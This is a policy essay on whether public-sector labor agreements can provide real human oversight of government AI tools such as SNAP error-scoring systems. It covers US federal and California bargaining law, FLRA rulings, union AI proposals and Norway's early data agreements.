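# Labor agreements as a source of oversight over AI in government work

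## What can a labor agreement oversee when a government uses AI?

A labor agreement is a contract between an employer and a union that sets pay, hours and working conditions for a group of employees. Many government employees covered by these agreements now work with software that helps decide what happens to members of the public. Hinkley (2023), in *Technology in the Public Sector and the Future of Government Work*, found American agencies using predictive tools to flag children at risk of harm and identify defendants suitable for release before trial, and artificial intelligence to rule on disability claims. Unions have started to bargain over such software. In March 2025, SEIU Local 668, which represents Pennsylvania's social-services and benefits workers, joined the governor to announce terms on generative AI. According to Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, the terms include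 a worker board to oversee the tools and strong protections for a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or makes a decision in which AI plays a part. Such protections might give the public some real oversight of government AI, or they might do little more than keep a position filled, depending on the details of labor law.

### One score, two kinds of decision

Carol Dietz, an invented caseworker, handles applications in a county office for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a food assistance program that the federal government regulates and the states run. Her agency buys a tool that reads each application and scores it from 0 to 100 for the chance that it contains an error. If the score is above 70, the office holds the application and asks for more documents. Dietz can release a held application if she thinks the score is wrong. The tool counts how often she does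 so, and her supervisor sees the count.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Understanding Risk Assessment in SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that 15 of the 44 agencies surveyed in 2024 used a tool to pick out cases at higher risk of payment errors. The researchers had enough data to test how well three of the tools identified risk. The Kansas and Missouri tools failed to find the cases with errors, though they did spare caseworkers a second look at cases unlikely to have any. Rhode Island's tool found the errors but also tended to flag cases without them.

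More tools have arrived since. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes a state official telling legislators that an AI case reader would let the department scan every case before the money goes out. A spokesperson said eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions. In Pennsylvania, the Shapiro Administration launched a case checker that sends supervisors daily reports of likely errors. It also launched an AI tool that checks whether uploaded documents are legible, which the state says "will not determine eligibility".

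Michigan and Pennsylvania both point to the same motive. A 2025 federal law makes states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits according to their payment error rate. Michigan Advance notes that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error under that measure. An agency could therefore lower its error rate with a tool that does nothing for wrongly rejected applicants, who depend on someone like Dietz to notice the mistake.

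In Dietz's office, the score affects two decisions. One is whether to hold or reject an application, which is a public-facing decision, meaning a decision about a member of the public. The other is Dietz's annual evaluation, which uses her release count. Evaluation, hiring and discipline are employment decisions, meaning decisions about a worker.

A contract clause can govern either of these without governing the other. If the contract forbids the agency to discipline an employee solely on the basis of an AI system's output, Dietz gains real protection, but the agency can still let the tool reject applications with no human involved. If the contract instead requires a caseworker to make every eligibility decision, a person decides the applicant's case, but the supervisor can still mark Dietz down for each application she releases. The two do interact, since a caseworker who is marked down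 for every release will probably release fewer applications.

Legislation also treats AI used to manage workers separately from AI used to deliver public services. Rodriguez's *Making AI Work for Labor* lists the New York measures supported by DC 37, a large union of New York City employees. The BOT Act would regulate tools that evaluate work or drive hiring and promotion. The LOADinG Act restricts automated decision-making in the delivery of public services.

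### The vocabulary of public-sector bargaining

Dietz belongs to a bargaining unit, which Michigan State University's *Glossary of Collective Bargaining Terms* defines as a group of employees with a clear community of interest whom a union represents. The union and the county negotiate the unit's main written contract, called a collective bargaining agreement. Public employers in California usually call it a memorandum of understanding.

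Unions and government employers may also sign side letters. Santa Clara County's *Side letter agreements* defines a side letter as an agreement that accompanies the main contract without being part of it, and that adds, clarifies or amends terms. Side letters are convenient for a new subject like AI because nobody has to reopen the whole contract. But their enforceability varies widely, even between letters attached to the same contract. In SEIU Local 1000's *Side Letters* (2025) with the State of California, a letter on union access to worksites lets either side take an unresolved dispute straight to arbitration. Under another, which promises that student assistants will not displace union-represented employees, a complaint can go through three steps but cannot go to arbitration. A third, on information about where employees work, is excluded from the complaint procedure entirely. A telework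 side letter for PECG, the union of California's state engineers, expressly allows both grievances and arbitration. A signed agreement on AI may therefore be enforceable or not.

Management rights are the matters that law or contract reserves to the employer, and they often include technology. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Matters subject to collective bargaining*, a public employer keeps the right to determine "utilization of technology" unless it agrees otherwise in a contract. The Pennsylvania Statutes contain the same phrase, but the employer there must discuss the impact of its technology policies on working conditions if the union asks. How much room these laws leave for bargaining over an AI system is a separate legal question. Dietz's county probably did not need the union's consent to buy the tool, and the union had to win any say over its use.

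If the union believes the county has broken the agreement, it files a formal complaint, called a grievance. An unresolved grievance may go to arbitration, in which a neutral person hears both sides and decides. The Illinois Labor Relations Board distinguishes grievance arbitration, which settles a dispute over the meaning or application of an existing agreement, from interest arbitration, which settles what a new agreement will contain. Dietz's union would use grievance arbitration if the contract promised human review and the county let the tool reject applications on its own. It would need interest arbitration if the contract had no such promise and talks to add one had failed.

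Access to either procedure is uneven. Illinois requires interest arbitration for police, firefighters and similar units, whose members may not strike; other units can use it only if both sides agree. Sonoma County's *Labor Relations Glossary of Terms* says an arbitrator's decision on a grievance may be binding or advisory, depending on the agreement.

### The applicant is not a party

The parties to Dietz's contract are the county and her union, and Dietz herself may not be one. In the New York Appellate Division's *Matter of Brockway (County of Onondaga)* (2024), individual corrections employees asked a court to modify an arbitrator's award on pandemic pay. The court refused because only parties to the agreement could challenge the award, unless the agreement gave that right to others, and this agreement neither made employees parties nor let them request arbitration. Similarly, under the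 U.S. Code, a federal employee may present a grievance alone, but only the union or the agency may invoke binding arbitration. If the county drops human review and the union would rather spend its money on a pay dispute, Dietz has little recourse under the contract.

The applicant whose form scored 74 has even less access to the grievance process. The federal definition of a grievance, which appears beside the U.S. Code's *Employees' rights* (2011), covers complaints by employees, unions and agencies, but not by members of the public. Courts have been reluctant to give the public a role. In the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Loigman v. Township Committee* (1997), a resident and taxpayer sued to make his township honor a pay clause in its contract with senior police officers. He won at trial but lost on appeal. The appellate judges accepted that a taxpayer might challenge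 a labor agreement as illegal, but held that he could not enforce one and that its arbitration clause did not apply to him. They worried that residents with competing interests could cripple the government with such suits.

An earlier New Jersey ruling comes closer to the applicant's situation, because the plaintiffs were the people the service existed to help. In *Woodbridge State School Parents Ass'n v. American Federation of State* (1981), families with relatives in a state institution for people with severe disabilities asked the New Jersey Superior Court for an order against strikes by the institution's care staff. They argued that they were beneficiaries of the union contract. The judge conceded that people in their position might go without urgent services and have no remedy if only the employer could act, but he still denied them standing. At most, they could ask a court to order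 the State to enforce its employees' duties.

Both cases come from one state, and neither concerned AI or benefits. The exception in the New York rule also suggests that a union and an employer could give applicants rights in a contract, though neither has an obvious reason to. Without such a term, the applicant relies on the agency's appeal process and the constitutional right to due process. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, told Michigan Advance that they are entitled to human review at some point, and that she has few other legal grounds to use.

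### Five conditions of oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient for effective oversight. The overseer must have causal power over the outcome, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates epistemic access as enough knowledge of the system, its current state, the available interventions and their consequences. Self-control means acting autonomously and staying focused on the task, and having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

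The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), operators need the power to override the system, freedom from repercussions when they do, and the information to evaluate its decisions.

These accounts concern a person at a screen. A labor agreement is a promise about that person, so it also matters whether the promise covers the decision and whether anyone can make the employer keep it. Together with the conditions from those accounts, these make five, which serve as the standard from here on.

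1. Coverage: does the clause cover the decision? A rule about discipline gives no protection to a rejected applicant, however strong its wording.
2. Information: does someone know how the system works and how it fails? Dietz cannot catch an error that she has no means of recognizing.
3. Authority: may that person change the result? Without this, a reviewer can only watch the mistake go through.
4. Capacity: does the reviewer have the time and training? A right to examine each case is worth little to a caseworker with two minutes per case.
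5. Remedy: can anyone compel compliance? If nobody can, the other four last only as long as the employer finds them convenient.

Authority to override an AI system has to include protection from informal punishment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding must not harm an employee's career under a throughput metric. Dietz's release count could easily become such a metric. The paper also calls for training that includes cases in which the system is known to be wrong, which is a more demanding standard than a vendor demonstration.

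Staff capacity is the condition for oversight that conflicts most with agencies' reasons for buying AI tools. Ho, Martin and colleagues describe understaffed state agencies experimenting with AI in benefits administration, one of which credited its system with clearing a massive backlog in a month. Hinkley argues that technology is riskiest when an agency introduces it where workers are already overwhelmed, because nobody has time to check whether it works. She also cites research in which people were reluctant to depart from what the analytics suggested. This reluctance is part of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it.

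Human review can fail when a single condition is missing, as it did in Michigan. In 2013, the state introduced MiDAS, a system to automate reviews of unemployment claims. According to Michigan Advance, the state charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation in the first two years. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 cases that the system had marked as fraudulent and found no fraud in 93% of them. People could get a human review by appealing to an administrative law judge, who had ample authority. But Gilman said the review was meaningless because nobody could explain how the system had reached its determinations.

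How fully the conditions must be met depends on the setting. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* says that some settings may require less knowledge or power than others, and a checklist from EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high. A tool that rejects blurry uploads needs less oversight than one that can delay a family's food benefits.

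The standard leaves out fitting intentions because no contract can supply them. They still matter because a union has its own reasons for wanting a person in Dietz's job.

### Two readings of the agreements

On one reading, labor agreements bring expert scrutiny to government AI where it affects the public. Caseworkers know the rules and how applications usually go wrong, and they see a bad pattern long before an auditor does. A contract gives them some protection when they object. Hinkley takes roughly this view, arguing that governments should involve workers in designing and evaluating advanced systems because public workers help judge whether a program serves the people it is meant for.

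Henry Garrido, who heads the union DC 37, said that the contractor Maximus had processed more than 30,000 cases incorrectly with its AI program, and that his members worked overtime to fix the errors. In training slides for its staff, the public employees' union AFSCME (2025) says its role is to protect both its members and the quality of public services. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also presents the two aims as compatible. Route Fifty's *How to protect public sector workers against AI’s rise in government* (2025) reports on the federation's proposals for governments and unions to introduce AI together. Applicants are badly placed to provide this oversight themselves. A lawyer who represented people falsely accused in Michigan pointed out that those who rely on benefits have the least access to legal help.

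A competing interpretation is that the agreements use the language of oversight to protect staffing. A union answers to its members, and applicants for benefits do not vote in its elections. Rodriguez warns of wrongful denials of SNAP and Medicaid, but opens the article by saying that DC 37 "draws the line when AI threatens to replace union jobs". In a one-page guide, AFSCME (2025) criticizes errors in benefits determination, but the first item on its list of things to look out for is the automation of bargaining-unit work.

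Unions' actions in legislatures support this reading more than their choice of words does. A California senator proposed a bill to require human involvement whenever an agency rejects a person's application for benefits or a license. ArcaMax reports that SEIU California opposed it, citing possible effects on contract negotiations and a lack of engagement by lawmakers. Another California bill, AB 2656, comes from an association of police unions that presents it as a transparency measure. But the advance notice it requires would go to unions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus*. On the staffing reading, a clause that requires human review achieves its purpose once a human holds the position, even if that person approves every score without reading it.

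Everyone involved could be sincere under either reading. Dietz's union could care about wrongly rejected families and still trade away her review time for a promise of no layoffs. But the two readings lead to different expectations about the contracts. If the aim is scrutiny, the contracts should have clauses on public-facing decisions, with access to error rates, time to review and a route to arbitration. If the aim is staffing, the enforceable terms should mostly cover notice, retraining and layoffs, and any promise of human review should lack the means to carry it out.

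## Must a government bargain before it adopts an AI system?

A union that wants any of the five conditions in its contract first has to get the employer to discuss them. Most American governments that bargain with their employees can decide to buy an AI system without negotiating, but they must negotiate over many of its effects on the people who work with it. Dietz's union therefore has to present its proposals as responses to the scoring tool's effects on caseworkers, and some proposals fit that description much better than others.

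### The decision and its effects

If a subject of bargaining is mandatory, the employer must negotiate over it when the union asks. If it is permissive, the employer may negotiate or refuse. If it is prohibited, the law forbids an agreement even when both sides want one.

The choice of technology is rarely a mandatory subject of bargaining. Employers argue that they could not run an organization if they had to negotiate over every tool. Public employers add that voters elect officials, not the union, to decide how to provide services. The Association of Washington Cities' *Action needed 2025 AI bargaining bill revived and scheduled for committee vote* (2026) makes this argument against a state AI bill, warning that the bill would hurt elected leaders' ability to respond to their communities.

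A new system still changes the jobs around it. The scoring tool might give Dietz more documents to check, require new skills and alter what her supervisor measures. Employers usually have to negotiate over these effects, which is called impact or effects bargaining. The union cannot use this bargaining to stop the purchase, but it can seek training, a lighter caseload or limits on how the supervisor uses the release count.

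Bargaining is an awkward way to protect the applicant whose form scored 74. The union gets a proposal into bargaining by showing how the tool affects Dietz, so a wrongly held application helps the union's case only if the mistake also causes problems for her.

### What federal agencies must discuss

Federal employees bargain under a 1978 statute that separates management's rights from the union's in 5 U.S.C. 7106. Subsection (a), which Counsel Stack's *5 U.S.C. § 7106 (Management rights)* reproduces, reserves to management the power to set an agency's mission, budget, organization and number of employees, and to hire, lay off and discipline employees and assign work. A proposal that affects one of these rights is prohibited unless it fits an exception in subsection (b).

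The exception closest to AI is (b)(1) of *§ 7106. Management rights*, published by the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), which administers the statute. It lets an agency choose whether to negotiate over the "technology, methods, and means of performing work", which makes technology a permissive subject of bargaining. The FLRA's *Guide to Negotiability Under the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statute* (2026) defines technology as the technical method used to accomplish or further the agency's work. Whoever invokes this category must show how the technology relates to that work and how the bargaining proposal would interfere with the purpose of adopting it. An older federal *Labor-Management Relations Glossary* lists telephones, calculators, computer terminals and textbooks as technology, so a scoring tool would probably qualify.

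An agency that starts bargaining over a permissive subject can stop at any time before it reaches an agreement. Once it has agreed, the agency head cannot reject the term merely because the agency could have refused to discuss it, and an arbitrator can enforce the term. A federal union could therefore gain a binding say over the choice of an AI system, but only if the agency is willing to grant one.

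Bargaining is mandatory under the other two exceptions. An agency must negotiate over the procedures managers will follow when they use their rights, under (b)(2), and over "appropriate arrangements" for employees whom those decisions harm, under (b)(3). If a proposal about technology also qualifies as a procedure or an appropriate arrangement, the agency has to negotiate over it, so the proposal's wording can matter as much as its subject.

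The FLRA has accepted advance notice as a procedure, along with requirements that managers keep certain records or show them to employees. It has also accepted advisory committees with union members, provided the committees are not an integral part of management's decision-making. It has refused to treat proposals as procedures if they make a management decision depend on the union's consent or restrict management according to the results of a study.

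These distinctions create problems for some of the strongest clauses unions have drafted. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the largest union of federal workers, offers model clauses in its *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. One would require a pilot program before any agency-wide use of AI that affects working conditions. Another would bar an agency from using AI to evaluate job candidates until it had completed an impact assessment. Both make management wait for an event or a favorable study result, so an agency could plausibly argue that neither is a procedure. The agency might still agree to them voluntarily, or the union might defend them as arrangements.

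### The excessive-interference test

To decide whether an arrangement is appropriate, the FLRA uses a test from a 1986 case involving the National Association of Government Employees. The union must first identify a harm to employees that management's use of a right causes or will foreseeably cause, and a speculative harm is not enough. The proposal must then target the employees who suffer that harm, although the FLRA allows broader preventive measures when nobody can tell in advance whom the decision will hurt.

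If the proposal gets this far, the FLRA asks whether it "excessively interferes" with management's right. The FLRA weighs the benefit to employees against the burden on management, and the agency must bargain only if the benefit is greater. Suppose Dietz were a federal employee and her union proposed ten minutes of review for every held application. The union could argue that hurried reviews expose caseworkers to discipline for errors, and the agency could respond that ten minutes per case would create a backlog.

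No one represents the applicant in this test. A wrongly denied family might be the best reason for the ten minutes, but its interest counts only as far as it coincides with the caseworker's. Unions therefore have a legal reason to write proposals about stress, evaluations and discipline even when they care about the public, which makes it harder to infer their motives from what they propose.

In the closest precedents on review time, the FLRA reached opposite results on "adjudication time", working time set aside for deciding cases. In one decision, it found that the benefit to employees outweighed the burden on management. In the other, from 2024, it found the opposite for a similar provision. The FLRA attributes the difference to each case's facts and arguments, and urges both sides to be as specific as possible. A union with records of how long reviews take would have a stronger case than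 one that only asserted that its members were rushed.

### How large an effect triggers bargaining?

For decades, the FLRA excused agencies from bargaining over changes that had only de minimis (trivial) effects on employees. In 2020, it adopted a higher threshold that would require bargaining only over changes with a "substantial impact" on a condition of employment. Agencies had asked for the change and called the new standard "clear and meaningful", according to the FLRA's policy statement.

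Unions challenged the policy in court. The D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, vacated it because the FLRA had not given adequate reasons. According to Justia's summary, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (2022), the court objected that the FLRA had discarded 35 years of precedent in a "cursory" statement. The court ruled on the quality of the explanation, so the FLRA could try again with a better one.

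In the FLRA's *Social Security Administration, Baltimore, Maryland (Respondent) and American Federation of Government Employees* (2026), all three members applied the de minimis test. But the majority said in a footnote that it was "not opposed to revisiting" the standard, and the third member objected that agencies and unions would remain in doubt about when they had to bargain.

The Social Security case concerned a rule that employees keep their Skype status accurate while at the office. The FLRA held that the agency could impose the rule without bargaining because its effects were de minimis. Employees already kept their status accurate, and the software updated it automatically. The judge who first heard the case had also found no evidence that managers used the rule in performance evaluations. The FLRA compared the rule to an earlier call-routing system whose effects were also de minimis.

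A second 2026 dispute shows that an unwelcome change can be too small to require bargaining. In the FLRA's *Prof'l Aviation Safety Specialists* (2026), employees had to start entering personal information, including Social Security numbers, in an outside computer system and upload a driver's license to log in. An arbitrator found the effect de minimis, and the FLRA deferred to his findings. In 2016, by contrast, the FLRA found that a change at a Social Security office required bargaining because it increased workloads and gave employees new duties.

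Dietz's tool would almost certainly pass the de minimis test, since it adds work and her supervisor uses the count in her evaluation. A program that checked in the background whether uploads were legible might not. The threshold measures effects on staff, so a tool could misjudge thousands of applicants and still require no bargaining if it didn't change the caseworkers' work. AFGE's model language is meant to avoid this argument by having both sides agree that every use of AI has more than a de minimis impact.

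### Has the FLRA ruled on AI?

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) decided to replace the software at its mortgage-insurance call centers. According to AFGE, HUD planned to have employees train AI models that would eventually do their jobs. The union says it learned the extent of the plan only when HUD handed over the project's statement of work after a mediation session. When the FLRA ordered HUD to resume bargaining, AFGE announced a victory on AI, though the decision is less clearly a ruling on AI than it first appears.

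The judge's decision, *U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024), never mentions AI and supports a much narrower reading. By failing to answer the complaint, HUD admitted that it had bargained without intending to reach an agreement. The judge ordered it to resume talks but declined to require bargaining over six specific union proposals, because nobody had established that they were negotiable. One would have spent any savings from the project on bonuses and pay increases, and another covered unspecified "advanced technologies".

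An FLRA regional director later wrote to HUD's lawyers that the department had to comply, including by negotiating over the software (Bartlett, 2024). That obligation comes from HUD's conduct in bargaining, and the case does not establish that an agency must bargain over AI. Under FLRA rules, a judge's decision that neither side appeals also sets no precedent.

HUD's union had already made a separate demand that did concern AI. In May 2024, a month before the judge's decision, HUD confirmed that it had enabled Microsoft's Copilot assistant in its meeting software. The union's response, Flynn's *Cease and Desist/Demand to Bargain the implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made 40 proposals, most of them about jobs, training, evaluation and discipline. None would require a person to decide a borrower's case. In October, AFGE Council 222's *AI Threatens Thousands of HUD Jobs* (2024)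 told members that management had denied that the demand existed, and it urged them to skip a voluntary AI skills assessment.

Some federal unions want Congress to settle the matter. IFPTE Local 777's *2026 Legislative Priority* (2026) asks for an amendment, or at least a formal statement of Congress's view, clarifying that AI affecting working conditions is a mandatory subject of bargaining. The request suggests that the FLRA has not already said so.

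### Asking for information

A union cannot bargain over effects it does not know about. Under 5 U.S.C. 7114(b)(4), a federal agency must give the union information that the agency normally keeps, that is reasonably available, and that the union needs for bargaining. The union must show a "particularized need" by explaining why it needs the information and how it will use it.

AFGE provides a template for such a request about AI. It asks for records from the past two years within 14 days, including:

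- a list of AI programs that the agency uses or has decided to introduce
- a description of each program's work, the data it collects and the occupations of employees in related jobs
- each program's name and version
- the dates of its introduction and any rollout schedule
- guidance from the vendor or other outside parties

The template justifies the request on the grounds that the union needs the information to analyze effects on employees, prepare for negotiations and decide whether to file a grievance. Information about occupations fits these purposes well. A request for error rates among applicants is harder to justify, and a union would probably have to connect them to effects on employees, such as extra work or unfair evaluations.

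AFSCME's training slides suggest asking state and local employers for studies of the system's accuracy and an explanation of how staff can override its decisions. This information would help Dietz's union much more than a version number, because it could show whether the tool makes mistakes that a caseworker has no practical way to correct.

### Agencies outside the statute

Once the president excludes an agency from the statute, a union there can no longer use the statute to demand notice of an AI system or negotiations over its effects. The law allows exclusions on national security grounds, and President Trump used that power far more widely than his predecessors had. He issued exclusion orders on March 27 and August 28, 2025, according to Congress Docket's *Protect America's Workforce Act* (2025), which summarizes a Senate bill. The AFL-CIO's *Restore defense workers' union contracts*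 says that 300,000 civilian employees of the Defense Department lost their contracts.

Unions sued, and some district judges sided with them at first, but in 2025 appeals courts put early injunctions against the March order on hold. The dispute was still going on in July 2026. Wagner (2026), in *Unions ask for injunction restoring collective bargaining at Defense*, reports that two unions asked a court to restore bargaining at the Defense Department, citing ways the Pentagon had departed from the administration's own guidance.

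Congress is partway to reversing the orders. The House passed the Protect America's Workforce Act on December 11, 2025, by 231 to 195, according to What The Vote's *Protect America's Workforce Act*. The bill reached the Senate four days later, and Congress Docket lists no action since. The House version would cancel only the March order, while the Senate bill would cancel both. In September 2026, the AFL-CIO was still using *Tell the Senate to Pass the Protect America's Workforce Act* to ask the public to lobby senators.

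Lawmakers are making a narrower attempt through the annual defense bill. Wagner (2026) reports in *Union renews call for lawmakers to override Trump's anti-union EO* that the House included a provision against the order in 2025, but the Senate removed it. The House's bill for fiscal 2027 would limit the use of funds to restrict collective bargaining. IFPTE, a union of professional and technical workers, has asked negotiators from both chambers to keep that limit. In November 2026, the AFL-CIO expected a vote before the end of the year.

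### California

State and local employees bargain under state law, so the federal orders do not affect them. California's Meyers-Milias-Brown Act of 1968 requires most local governments to "meet and confer" (bargain) in good faith over wages, hours and other terms of employment. The act excludes the "merits, necessity, or organization" of a public service from bargaining. A county that replaced its benefits office with an online portal would rely on that exclusion, while the union would point to the jobs affected.

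The California Supreme Court set out a test for such conflicts in *Claremont Police Officers Association v. City of Claremont* (2006). A court first asks whether the employer's action has a significant and adverse effect on wages, hours or working conditions. If not, the employer has no duty to bargain. If so, the court asks whether the effect comes from carrying out a fundamental managerial or policy decision. If not, the employer must bargain. If so, the court weighs the employer's need to make the decision freely against the benefit of bargaining to labor relations.

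The Claremont officers lost at the first step. The city had told them to fill out a form after vehicle stops that included the driver's perceived race, so that it could study racial profiling. Each form took about two minutes, and the court found that the requirement had no significant adverse effect on working conditions, so the city had no duty to bargain. A county could make the same argument about an AI tool that added a few clicks to each application. The argument would be harder to make if the tool changed how supervisors rated caseworkers.

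A government may have to bargain over the effects of a decision even when it can make the decision alone. In a 2011 case about firefighter layoffs in Richmond, the same court held that the city could decide on layoffs without bargaining but had to bargain over effects such as the workload and safety of the remaining firefighters. Likewise, Dietz's union could probably demand bargaining over a heavier caseload after the county bought its tool, though perhaps not over the purchase.

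A duty to bargain does not guarantee an agreement. If talks reach an impasse, where further negotiation looks futile, the union may call for fact-finding. A three-member panel hears evidence and recommends terms, but neither side has to accept them. An employer not required to use interest arbitration may then hold a public hearing and impose its last, best and final offer. A state appeals court confirmed in 2016 that fact-finding is also available in disputes over the effects of a single decision.

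Suppose Dietz worked for a California county that offered one hour of training on the scoring tool and no extra review time. The union could reject the offer and win a favorable recommendation from the panel, but the county could still lawfully impose its offer after bargaining in good faith. The county could not impose a full memorandum of understanding, and the union could raise the subject again in later talks. For federal employees, by contrast, the Federal Service Impasses Panel can impose contract terms on an agency that does not want them.

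### Two attempts to reach the decision itself

Washington State's legislature considered House Bill 1622, which would have required public employers to bargain over their use of AI if it affected wages or performance evaluations, according to Route Fifty's *Washington lawmakers to consider requiring union talks over government use of AI* (2025). Existing law especially limits bargaining for the state's own workforce, because it lists "the use of technology" among the management rights over which the state may not bargain.

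Supporters and opponents of the bill agreed that employers already had to bargain over many of AI's effects, but disagreed about whether that was enough. April Sims, who leads the state labor council, argued that this bargaining happens after implementation and that the bill would move it earlier, according to GeekWire's *AI bargaining bill returns as Washington lawmakers weigh new rules*. Timing matters for oversight because an agency that has already signed a vendor contract may be unable to add an override button or get access to error rates. The cities' association replied that the bill went beyond timing because a business decision by elected city leaders would itself be subject to bargaining for the first time.

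The bill passed the House in March 2025, mostly along party lines, and stalled in the Senate. A House committee approved it again in early 2026, but The Stand (2026), the labor council's news site, soon listed it among bills that were not advancing. BillTrack50's *WA HB1622* (2025) records it as dead on March 12, 2026. Washington's unions still have to rely mainly on impact bargaining.

In Michigan, SEIU Local 517M is trying to influence the same decision through existing rules. The state's Civil Service Commission, which oversees the working conditions of about 50,000 state employees, also regulates when agencies may outsource work. On May 13, 2026, it set up a task force to review its contracting practices. The Mackinac Center's *Should government unions have the power to block AI?* (2026) quotes Joseph Bellgowan, a labor relations specialist at the union, arguing that it "is subcontracting"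 when AI does work that a classified employee (one who holds a position in the state's civil service) would otherwise do.

If the commission accepted this, an agency might have to justify some AI systems under the outsourcing rules before using them, regardless of the law on technology. The argument is strongest when a vendor's system takes over a whole task, such as deciding which applications to reject, and weaker when the system produces a score that Dietz reads before deciding for herself. It also needs a limit, because spreadsheets and online forms do work that clerks once did, and few people would call using them subcontracting.

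Michael Reitz of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argues that governments should not judge technology by whether it preserves existing jobs. He compares the unions' position to dockworkers' resistance to the shipping container, which cost jobs but made trade much cheaper. This is a serious objection to using outsourcing rules to keep positions filled, but a weaker one to human review of benefit decisions, where a person is kept to catch mistakes that harm applicants. The subcontracting argument does not distinguish between these purposes, since it would cover an accurate system that replaced a clerk but not a faulty one that only advised Dietz.

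The strength of this argument also depends on the jurisdiction. Federal law reserves decisions about contracting out to management, so calling AI a subcontractor would do little to help a federal union. California courts have sometimes required bargaining over outsourcing, including when the city of Rialto planned to hand its policing to the county sheriff. A California union could at least argue that replacing caseworkers with a vendor's system also requires bargaining.

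### Five proposals for Dietz's office

The table sorts five proposals that Dietz's union might make about the scoring tool, first as if she worked for a federal agency still covered by the statute, then as if she worked for a California county.

| Proposal | Federal agency | California county |
|---|---|---|
| Union veto on the purchase | No duty to discuss; the agency may choose to | Probably no duty to discuss |
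| Advance notice of the tool | Must discuss | Must discuss if the tool significantly affects working conditions |
| Right to override a score without punishment | Uncertain | Protection from punishment: probably must discuss. Authority over the application: uncertain |
| Ten minutes to review each held application | Uncertain | Probably must discuss as a workload issue |
| Ban on layoffs caused by the tool | Probably prohibited as a flat ban; must discuss suitable help for affected staff | No duty to discuss a ban; must discuss the effects of layoffs |

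These predictions come from rulings on older subjects and assume that the tool's effects are large enough to trigger bargaining. They also depend on how the union words its proposals. Notice is its safest request, but a proposal for "notice and consent" would give the union a veto.

The override right is the hardest to classify because it combines two requests. The first would let Dietz release an application despite its score. An agency could call this an attempt to control how it decides cases, a subject a federal union can negotiate over only if the agency is willing. The second would bar her supervisor from holding those releases against her. This looks more like an ordinary working condition, but the FLRA has refused to treat proposals as procedures when they stop managers from holding employees accountable for their work or from using particular methods to monitor it.

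A federal union would do better to propose a narrower arrangement, in which the agency promises not to lower a caseworker's rating for releasing an application if she recorded a reason that the rules support. Managers could still correct careless work, and Dietz would have some protection when the score was wrong. Flynn's demand at HUD was broader. It treated the introduction of AI as a factor beyond employees' control that could not hurt their evaluations. An agency could object that this would excuse poor work unrelated to AI.

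Review time has a better chance in California because workload is a familiar subject of bargaining there. In 1974, the state supreme court held that the city of Vallejo had to bargain over firefighter staffing to the extent that it affected workload and safety. Dietz's union could argue that the tool had added a task without adding time to do it. The county might answer that requiring a fixed ten minutes per application would dictate how it provides the service. A more flexible limit on caseloads would be easier to defend.

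A ban on layoffs seems to be the purest form of job protection, but unions can't easily demand one under either legal system. Federal law reserves layoff decisions to management, and a California county may agree to a ban but can refuse to discuss one. Federal agencies and California counties would both have to discuss more limited help for affected employees, such as retraining. If contracts turn out to cover notice and retraining more than human review, part of the reason may be that employers had to discuss those subjects and could more easily refuse the rest.

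## What did public unions win over earlier automation?

Unions bargained over machines long before AI, and many of the clauses they now propose adapt older ones. Most of the older clauses protected employees from the effects of new equipment, but a few also gave employees a part in designing it. Norway's state employees won the right to help shape a planned computer system and read its documentation, but their contract excluded from bargaining any decisions that mainly concerned the public.

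### Norway's first data agreements

In the late 1960s, local branches of Norway's metalworkers' union began asking headquarters about computer-controlled machine tools, but headquarters knew little more than they did. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) describes how the union got public research money to study the tools, over the objections of the employers' association. The project began in January 1971 at the Norwegian Computing Center under Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped design the programming language Simula.

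Under the first plan, researchers would study industrial planning systems and write reports. Nygaard began to suspect that shop stewards, the employees who represent a union at the workplace, would not use the reports. The project therefore redefined its "results" as anything the union did, with the project's help, to gain more influence over computing at work. The researchers wrote a textbook, and union branches at four companies studied their own workplaces. The branch at Kongsberg, for instance, evaluated a new control system. By the time the project ended in 1973, about 120 people had helped write its reports.

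The following year, a branch at Viking-Askim asked Nygaard for help with a planned system to control tire production. The branch won what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, a contract on how an employer introduces and uses computers. It gave employees a right to information and a part in designing the system. In 1975, the main union confederation, LO, and the employers' confederation, N.A.F., signed a national framework for private companies, and the state signed a similar agreement with its own unions. A 1977 law then gave workers in all Norwegian enterprises a right to training in planning and control systems and a part in designing them.

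These unions had taught themselves about computers before they won access to the documents. Access does little for a union if nobody on its side can read a system specification. The private-sector agreements built on that expertise. LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1978* recognized stewards elected specifically to deal with computer systems, and their *Basic Agreement of 1982* let stewards consult outside experts at the company's expense if management consented.

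### What state employees could see and stop

Fuller rules replaced the state's 1975 agreement a few years later. They appear in Norsk Tjenestemannslag's *Hovedavtalen for arbeidstakere i staten* (1980), a booklet the union printed for its members. An agency had to tell the unions about its plans without being asked and as early as possible, but the contract set no minimum notice period. If a union demanded negotiations, they had to start within a week, and either side could insist on ending them a week after that.

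Employees had a right to help design any system that would directly affect them. Those who joined a project could read all of its documentation and ask for a study of alternatives, limited to what a sound choice required. Staff could also elect data stewards, and the agency had to give them access to all documentation on its projects, programs and machines, as well as working conditions that let them study its use of computers.

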